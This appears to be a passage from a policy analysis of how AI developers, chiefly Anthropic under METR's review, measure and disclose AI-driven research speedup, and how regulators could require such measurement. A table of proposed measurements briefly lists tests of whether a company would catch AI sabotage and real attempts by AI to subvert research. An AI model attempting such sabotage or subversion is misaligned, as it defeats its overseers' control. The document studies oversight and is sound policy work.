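Much of the evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought that too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the survey was poorly framed. In earlier research, it had found that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and because fewer than 20 people had responded, that answer made up more than 5% of the sample. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could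 do all of it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the February report. It based its agreement on what had come out since, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

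This survey closely resembles the invented one in which nearly everybody picks "more than 25%". Anthropic could easily have asked more people and offered finer answers. But it was already monitoring for acceleration by other means, and in April it polled 130 people for Claude Mythos Preview. A company that wanted an imprecise survey would have had no reason to improve it, so the February survey was more likely a rough start than a way to avoid finding out how large the speedup was.

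In the April results, staff put their productivity gain at about 4x, while Anthropic said that its speedup was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a literal 4x gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if its technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including time spent in meetings or thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. If the gain were real, the formula that Kwa later used would convert it to a company speedup of 4^0.55, or 2.1x, which is above the 2x threshold.

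Mythos Preview was also a sudden jump in ability, which by itself might have suggested that progress had doubled. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, and called this both its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Acceleration from human ideas doesn't cross the line, so whether the line had been crossed depended on what caused the jump, and outsiders had to trust Anthropic about that.

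### Just under two in August

In its second risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that the company's best tests of its models on research tasks were no longer hard enough to tell the models apart.

The public report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an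 acceleration of 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the policy's threshold of two and how unsure the company was. Because of that threshold, the choice between "less than two" and "about two" decides whether a reader thinks the company has new duties.

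Part of the gap may arise because the public claim and the July threshold use different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which is research speedup as defined here. The July threshold, like Davidson's, compares overall progress with its own past rate. Progress can become twice as fast while the speedup from AI is still below 2x. The August sentence could therefore have been true of research speedup while the policy depended on overall progress.

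In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low from the models Anthropic had on July 15, the last date the report covered. But METR thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

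The policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, ask for an outside review of a risk report. The Trust hadn't done so when Mowshowitz went through the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should next time. By then, however, Anthropic had already invited METR to examine its claim.

Anthropic's next published figures were lower than its private one. Its September estimate of at least 1.5x came from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a new model. That estimate doesn't show which side of the 2x threshold the speedup was on, because 3x is also at least 1.5x. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

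### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR had far more access than any outsider had previously reported. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, headcounts, the computing power Anthropic used for training in different areas, staff surveys by team and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic refused a few requests because it thought the material too sensitive. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

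Mowshowitz quotes METR as believing that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring how much AI speeds up its research. They met with METR often, and collected and analysed data for it. Having such specialists is hard to reconcile with Anthropic preferring not to know.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

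The estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Including the unreleased models also helped METR tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

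Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

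METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and an answer that somebody can check. METR thought it might have overstated the acceleration because AECI favours such tasks, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow. It might also have understated the acceleration, since AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' usefulness in practice.

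### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training, but other causes were harder to rule out. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

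METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, after other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this guess from the public version. The guess still allows a rough conversion from METR's figure to research speedup. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would run at 1.18 times its old rate. The research speedup is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or 1.61x.

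| Progress compared with the old rate | What it would be without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.23x |
| 1.9x | 1.18x | 1.61x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.14x |

If AI caused 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, Anthropic's policy could trigger its duties at a research speedup of about 1.7x. A law that applied the same 2x threshold to the research speedup itself would trigger them much later, when progress reached almost 2.7 times its old rate.

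Anthropic's staff reported the 12x gain in October through informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. This was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

Cotra thinks the 12x may nevertheless be about right. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how well the algorithms use that power. Suppose that, before AI helped much, better algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the progress and extra computing power the rest. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

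If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, which gives 4x to 9x. Cotra then raises the estimate because ideas get harder to find, and a company that uses up the easy ones faster needs ever more labour to keep up the pace. Her final figure is about 10x, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

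Under Kwa's formula, however, a true 12x gain per researcher would mean a company speedup of 12^0.55, or 3.9x, far more than METR found. So the same Slack poll can agree closely with a doubling of progress or contradict it, depending on the assumptions, and nobody has good data for choosing between them. A regulator who asked companies only for staff surveys would have this problem every time.

### Who decides what the public sees

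METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

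METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It had found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in the result. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so readers without access to it can't tell whether they would interpret it differently.

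McCandlish, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still weighing the pros and cons.

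This argument is strongest for descriptions of which algorithms improved and by how much, which could clearly help a rival. A more precise estimate of the overall speedup would help a rival much less, yet METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but he thought the company had redacted aggressively and wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. Congress could read it without passing it on to OpenAI or Google, so McCandlish's reason for keeping the material from the public doesn't justify keeping it from legislators.

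The terms might have been stricter than Anthropic needed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees a separate, longer-term kind of access, under which it can redact a much narrower range of material, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. If that arrangement works, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that an outside assessment requires a general right to redact.

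### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

The company has since announced measures of that kind. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. By early December there was still no sign of the promised report, or of a formal decision that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

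Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) argues that nobody outside the company can confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will see training begin. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to improve security. Tech Trenches gives that disclosure some weight, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If Anthropic took these steps because its speedup had reached 2x, the threshold worked roughly as intended. Otherwise, we can't learn from them whether a company accepts the duties that its own measurement brings.

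METR's figures don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the 2x threshold. If we treat the confidence interval around 1.9x as a rough range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2x is about 40%, and that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method. An honest company could reach either conclusion. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could take its time over the analysis or choose the method that gave 1.4x. A company near the threshold can therefore measure carefully and still have considerable freedom over what it concludes.

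### Did the threshold discourage measurement?

Anthropic measured more as it approached the speedup that would trigger its duties. In February it relied on a survey with fewer than 20 respondents. By August it had a private estimate based on several indicators, and by October outsiders had spent 11 weeks examining its records. The models predict that a developer expecting a high figure has the most reason to avoid measuring. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic did the opposite, bringing METR in because it expected further acceleration. This is the best direct evidence against strategic ignorance that any AI developer has provided.

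This evidence is limited because a high figure supported Anthropic's campaign to slow the industry down, and because the company had removed the most burdensome consequence from its policy before it made most of these measurements. A law that forced a developer to stop training at a 2x speedup would give it a much stronger reason not to measure.

Anthropic's willingness to measure the speedup also didn't guarantee that the public would learn the result. Its public report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", but its private estimate was close enough to two that the company thought the speedup might have passed two. Outsiders learned this 12 weeks later, and only because METR had seen both versions and had the right to publish its conclusions. By the definitions used here, Anthropic wasn't strategically ignorant in August, but it did conceal part of what it knew. Fear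 of crossing the line could explain this, as could ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate.

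## Can a regulator require the measurement itself?

Anthropic chose to measure how much AI speeds up its research, under a policy that it wrote and could change. If a regulator required the measurement, a developer would break the law by not measuring, but it could still choose how carefully to measure.

### Removing the choice

The developer in the earlier example has a 40% chance of a high speedup. Under a disclosure duty, it loses $20 million by measuring and nothing by not measuring, so it would measure if the fine for failing to file a figure were more than $20 million. A developer with a 90% chance of a high speedup loses $70 million by measuring, so its fine would have to exceed $70 million. The largest penalties in the state laws are $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

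Requiring developers to measure and report their speedup would be simpler to enforce than requiring them to disclose any measurements they have. A regulator can tell whether a report has arrived, but it can't easily tell whether a developer has measured its speedup in secret. It also wouldn't have to work out whether a figure was missing because of strategic ignorance, difficulty or lack of interest.

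### What the rule would have to specify

Legislators would first have to choose whether developers must measure research speedup or the pace of progress compared with the past. A 2x threshold would trigger duties much earlier if it applied to the pace of progress, as Anthropic's does.

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a developer's benchmark scores rise by 10 points in one year, then by 13, 17 and 22 points in the next three. If the baseline is always the previous year, the developer reports a speedup of about 1.3x each time, even though its progress in the fourth year is 2.2 times as fast as in the first. A fixed baseline year would prevent this, though by 2030 a comparison with 2023 might be a poor guide to how fast people could work without AI.

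"Without AI" also needs a definition. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, programmers who were not allowed to use AI could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. An AI developer would need to know whether the comparison also excludes AI-generated training data. If that data is allowed, the estimate will leave out one of the areas where AI has helped most.

A yearly report might come too late, since the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads went from under 1% to 26% in six months. But full studies take time, and METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic. A regulator could ask for a short quarterly update from existing records and a full study once a year, with an extra full study when staff start using a much stronger model. The rule should cover every model that staff use for research, released or not, because METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when it included unreleased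 ones.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers a useful model for record-keeping. Casper, Bailey and Schreier wanted to stop developers from getting under legal thresholds by counting selectively the computing power and money that go into an AI system. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, leaving out the cost of another model that V3 had learned from. They would make developers count everything, including discarded versions, and submit an itemised report that an auditor could check. Developers could estimate what they can't measure precisely, as long as they explain how. A similar rule for speedup would require a developer to keep its raw data, its calculations and records of any study it cancelled.

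An executive and the lead researcher could both sign the report. The executive could certify that the researchers had received every record they asked for, much as American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. The lead researcher could certify the estimate and note any doubts about it. A researcher who had to sign Anthropic's public statement in August might have wanted it to mention that the speedup could already exceed 2x.

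### Trials that withhold AI

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps people is to withhold it at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first such trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and modify, who had worked on their project for an average of five years.

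The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had described the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces or by writing longer code.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so they were working 0.84 times as fast as without it. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or later tools, but it is still strong evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

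A trial like this is cheap. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, or about $74,000 for all the tasks, though the whole study cost more. Companies can also run trials on their own staff. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

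METR's method had become much harder to use when it tried to repeat its trial. From August 2025 it recruited 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and themselves 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once,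 so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method "now unreliable".

Missing tasks can make a trial understate how much AI speeds up work. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take nine hours each and five would take two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55, a gain of 1.82x. If the programmer keeps three of the two-hour tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 49 hours instead of 70, and the trial shows a gain of only 1.43x. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, raised the overall estimate from about 6% to about 20% by assuming large gains for the missing people and tasks. It used those assumptions to show how big the effect could be, not as a best guess.

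An AI company could order its staff to take part in a trial, which METR couldn't do. But the better AI gets, the more work a company loses by withholding it. Suppose 50 researchers do half their work without AI for two months. If AI makes them 1.2 times as productive, the company loses about 8 months of one researcher's work. If AI makes them three times as productive, it loses about 33. The companies that most concern the regulator would therefore lose the most work.

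METR has suggested several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid trials. Giving everybody the same tasks would stop people from withholding some of theirs, but a company that feared a high figure could pick tasks that AI does badly. Some people could instead work entirely without AI, but METR expects even fewer to volunteer for that. All of these designs measure the output of individuals, so a company would still have to work out how much AI speeds up its research as a whole.

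### What the other methods can show

Chan and colleagues rated how feasible it would be to collect each of the 14 measurements they proposed in March 2026. The table adds how each measurement could help estimate research speedup.

| Measurement | Feasibility | Use for estimating speedup |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Shows what AI could do, but not how much faster the company moves |
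| Staff surveys | High | Shows what staff believe |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | High | Rises with automation, but also with bigger training runs |
| Tests for AI behaviour that its developer didn't intend | High | None |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given ability | Moderate to high | Shows the pace of progress, but not its cause |
| How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | Shows how much goes to AI agents |
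| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Helps separate the effect of hiring from that of AI |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Little |
| Trials of people with AI, people alone and AI alone | Moderate | Shows the gain on the chosen tasks |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Shows which work AI has taken over |
| Tests of whether the company would catch AI sabotage | Low to moderate | None |
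| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | Little |
| Faults in work that AI produced | Low to moderate | Shows whether fast work is also sound |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | None |

None of the 14 measures research speedup itself, and several are about whether people can still supervise the research. Chan and colleagues think governments should develop ways to collect four of them confidentially: AI's role in major decisions, its attempts to subvert research, and the two measurements of computing power. None of the four shows how fast AI is progressing.

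Surveys are the cheapest method, but METR's first trial showed that they can be badly wrong. Chan and colleagues add that staff may overestimate a new tool and later take it for granted. Staff may also stop counting the gains from work that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as their job. A regulator could at least set the same questions for every company and have an outside body ask them, so that the companies' figures could be compared.

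Benchmark scores over time come closer to measuring the pace of progress. But benchmarks can become too easy, and different ones can show different trends. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. Scores also depend on the tools testers give a model. Companies usually want high scores, but a developer trying to stay under a speedup threshold could get low ones by testing its newest models with poor tools.

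Companies already keep records of computing power, spending and headcount, so reporting them would take little extra work. The records are also harder to distort than opinions, although companies may sort their work into different categories. Outsiders could use the records to estimate the speedup, even though they don't contain a figure for it. For example, Kwa's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on the share of time researchers previously spent coding, which he had to assume.

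### Proposals for compulsory reporting

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that policymakers should consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The support of senior people at two leading developers is some evidence against strategic ignorance, although it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

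The proposed reports would cover the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. They would also cover whatever holds research back, including shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs. Companies would describe how they supervise AI systems that do research, and would report incidents.

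One of the requested quantities is the "returns to research effort", or r, which indicates whether progress would speed up or fade once AI did all the research. The paper's model, which ignores shortages of computing power and data, is:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Using earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, the paper sets λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

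In two of the three fields of AI research that Ho and Whitfill studied, the plausible range for r included values below 1, so progress might fade instead. They had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers. Companies' own figures for spending on staff, experiments and AI agents would allow a much better estimate, so a regulator has good reason to demand them even if nobody can use them to calculate an exact speedup.

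The September paper suggests applying the strictest reporting and auditing to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some threshold for that ability. This could reintroduce the original problem, because somebody has to measure a company's AI before the rule can apply. California's thresholds of computing power and revenue don't have this weakness. The paper also suggests that outside auditors could work inside some companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

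IFP wants much the same information made public but would not require it by law. Its report responds to a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated research. IFP thinks staff should press their employers to publish measurements such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people step in, and how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

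IFP doesn't explain this choice in detail, but it wants near-term policies to cost little if the risks prove small and to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Requiring a speedup figure might conflict with both aims. The weakness of IFP's approach is that it would give companies that publish little now no new reason to publish more, and outsiders know least about those companies.

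IFP also describes two related federal bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks" from internal use. The phrase "an assessment" suggests more strongly than California's "any assessment" that developers must make one. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A developer that never checked for this ability could argue that its model had not demonstrated it, so this clause works more like a duty to disclose than a duty to measure.

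### The sceptical case

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, that government standards for AI development would probably make safety worse. He reasoned that nobody knows yet what the best practices are, and that more capable AI will change both what is possible and what is desirable. He preferred to leave the details to the companies for now. But he also thought the public shouldn't have to take companies at their word, and he criticised the California and New York laws for providing no way to check whether companies follow their own plans.

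Ball proposes private auditing under public oversight, as in company finance. In the US, a private non-profit supervised by a federal regulator sets accounting standards, and private firms check companies' accounts. By his rough calculation, auditors' fees average less than 0.1% of a listed company's revenue. For Anthropic, that would be less than about $44 million in 2026.

Financial auditors check accounts against accepted principles, but no such principles exist for research speedup. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own method, but not that the method was any good. Ball's argument is therefore a better reason to let experts outside government develop the method than to leave measurement voluntary.

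### Complying without learning much

A mandate that accepts any measurement method would change nothing for the developer in the example. The developer could submit the rough staff survey described earlier, which is too imprecise to show a high speedup.

Suppose the regulator rules out that survey but accepts a test that detects a high speedup only 30% of the time and never mistakes a low speedup for a high one. With a full study, the developer has a 40% chance of reporting a high figure, at an expected cost of 40. With the weak test, the chance is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% and the expected cost is 12. If the test costs 2 and gives the developer knowledge worth 10, its net value is 10 − 2 − 12 = −4, compared with −20 for the full study. The developer would choose a test with this cost and value over the full study unless it caught at least 70% of high speedups.

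Among 100 such developers, 40 would have a high speedup but only 12 would report one, so 28 of the 88 low reports would be wrong. After a low report, the regulator's estimate of the chance of a high speedup should fall only from 40% to 32%. Officials who took the 88 low reports at face value would be worse informed than if they had received none.

A developer could run a weak test by accident. By the usual statistical standard, a trial that detects an effect 30% of the time needs about five times as many tasks to detect it 90% of the time. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, but neither of its confidence intervals ruled out no effect. A company with those results could truthfully report that it had found no significant speedup, although METR believes AI probably did speed up the work.

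A developer could also choose among good methods. Suppose three approved methods each detect a high speedup 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the developer runs all three and submits the lowest result, it reports a high figure only when all three detect the speedup, which happens 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The developer would be concealing information it has, so a measurement mandate would also need a disclosure requirement.

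The choice of dates also matters, because a study run in a week like the one in August when OpenAI restricted its newest model could make AI look much less helpful than usual. Companies can also adapt to a test, as Volkswagen did when it wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran until the test was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this case to argue that any fixed measure becomes less informative once people know they will be judged by it.

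### Minimum standards

A regulator could already write standards against most of these tactics.

| Tactic | Standard that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Running a trial that is too small | Set a minimum chance of detecting a high speedup, such as 90% |
| Picking tasks that AI does badly | Have an outsider draw tasks at random from the company's records |
| Measuring in an untypical week | Cover the whole period, or let the regulator pick the dates |
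| Using last year as the baseline | Fix the baseline dates in the rule |
| Leaving out unreleased models | Cover every model that staff use for research |
| Submitting the lowest of several estimates | Have developers register their methods beforehand and report every result |

If the test detected 90% of high speedups, the developer's expected reporting cost would rise from 12 to 36. Among 100 developers, only 4 would have a high speedup but report a low one, and a developer that reported a low speedup would have a 6% chance of having a high one.

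However, the 90% standard can cover only the errors that come from studying too few people or tasks, which statisticians know how to calculate. It can't guarantee that a method measures the right thing, because nobody knows any company's true speedup well enough to check the method against it. METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and a larger sample wouldn't have shown which assumptions were right.

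A regulator doesn't yet have a firm scientific basis for prescribing how to divide an acceleration between AI and other causes, such as hiring, or how to convert staff productivity into a company's pace. Cotra's and Kwa's methods for that conversion give very different answers for Anthropic. The September paper leaves even a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future research.

The regulator could instead adopt a formula by convention, as tax authorities do when they decide how fast a machine loses value. All developers would use the same formula, with inputs from records that an auditor could check. But a developer that had to add expensive safeguards because of the formula could reasonably object that its true speedup was lower than the formula's estimate. A convention would therefore be easier to defend for reporting than for triggering safeguards.

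Any convention will also need frequent changes. Researchers with the Institute for Law & AI propose an approach called *Radical Optionality*, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 456* as giving governments tools now that they may need in a future crisis. It includes putting definitions in regulations, which officials can update faster than a statute. A legislature could write the duty to measure, the list of companies and the penalties into law, and leave the formula and baseline to a regulator. A proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology* would have each measure expire unless reviewers confirm that it still works, and would use several measures and evaluators instead of a single score. Using several measures makes the rule harder to game, but the regulator must then decide what to do when one shows 1.4x and another 2.2x.

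## What could make measuring the better choice?

A measurement mandate makes a reluctant developer produce a figure, but the developer still hopes for a low one. Legislators could instead change the costs so that a developer prefers to know its speedup. In the example, a developer under a disclosure duty loses $20 million by measuring if it has a 40% chance of a high speedup, and $70 million if the chance is 90%. A rule can eliminate this loss by making it more expensive not to measure or by making a high figure cheaper to report.

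### Treating an unmeasured speedup as high

Under a worst-case presumption, a developer that has not measured how much AI speeds up its research must adopt the safeguards required for a high speedup. The developer will then measure if those safeguards would burden it more than what it would lose by measuring.

| Burden on a developer with no figure | Which developers measure |
|---|---|
| 0 | Those with less than a 20% chance of a high speedup |
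| 20 | Less than 40% |
| 40 | Less than 60% |
| 70 | Less than 90% |
| 100 | All of them |

If a regulator treated developers that hadn't measured as average and set their burden at 40, those that were 90% sure of a high speedup would not measure, because they would expect a higher burden if they did. If the burden were 100, even a developer certain of a high speedup would measure, because it would have to pay for the safeguards anyway and might as well have the information. If it skipped the study, the regulator would not get the speedup figure, but the public would still have the safeguards.

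California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, gives businesses some reason to measure. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. It can skip the warning if the exposure is small enough, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. In court, the business has to prove that the exposure was that small. A business that never measured the exposure must therefore post a warning or risk a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

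Many businesses put up warning signs because that was cheaper than studying the exposure. Californians see the warnings in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and learn little from them about which exposures matter. If a developer with no speedup figure only had to post a public notice that it hadn't shown its speedup to be below 2x, every developer might post one. Proposition 65 also presumes the worst only about exposure to listed chemicals, so it gives companies no reason to test a chemical that nobody has studied.

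The European Union's REACH regulation of 2006 covers that case, under the principle "no data, no market". A company can't make or import a tonne or more of a chemical per year until it has registered the chemical with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. Companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals by 2018, the final deadline for those already on sale. The weakness of REACH is the quality of the registrations. The EU's chemicals agency has often found important data missing from those it checked, and companies can fill some gaps with data on similar substances.

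A presumption has the same weakness for speedup, because it gives a developer a reason to seek a low figure rather than an accurate one. The weak test described earlier, which catches only 30% of high speedups, costs the developer 4 on average, while a full study costs 20 and having no figure costs 100. The regulator would therefore have to accept only tests that met a minimum standard, as under a mandate.

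The more serious objection is that perhaps no developer can prove that its speedup is low. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9x, and the top of its confidence interval, 2.8x, was nearly one and a half times as high. A developer whose estimate was equally uncertain would need a figure below about 1.4x to confidently rule out 2x. Developers between 1.4x and 2x would have to pay for safeguards that the rule didn't intend for them. The regulator could avoid this by using the best estimate and ignoring the uncertainty, but then a developer could look for the method that gave the lowest estimate.

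### Reporting in confidence

So far, the whole cost of 100 has come from the regulator's safeguards. Suppose instead that the safeguards cost 40 and that the other 60 comes from lawsuits, hostile headlines and rivals learning from the report. If the developer reports only to the regulator, a high figure costs it 40. Measuring is then worth 20 − 0.4 × 40 = 4 to a developer with a 40% chance of a high speedup, so it measures. At 90%, measuring is worth 20 − 0.9 × 40 = −16, so the developer more likely to have a high speedup still doesn't measure, even when its report is confidential.

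*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed version of this arrangement. Three of its ten contributors were at Google DeepMind when they worked on it. Developers would tell governments about their current and planned training runs, including the computing power they use. Independent experts and other developers would see only information about risks and safeguards. A developer would receive its competitors' information only if it shared its own.

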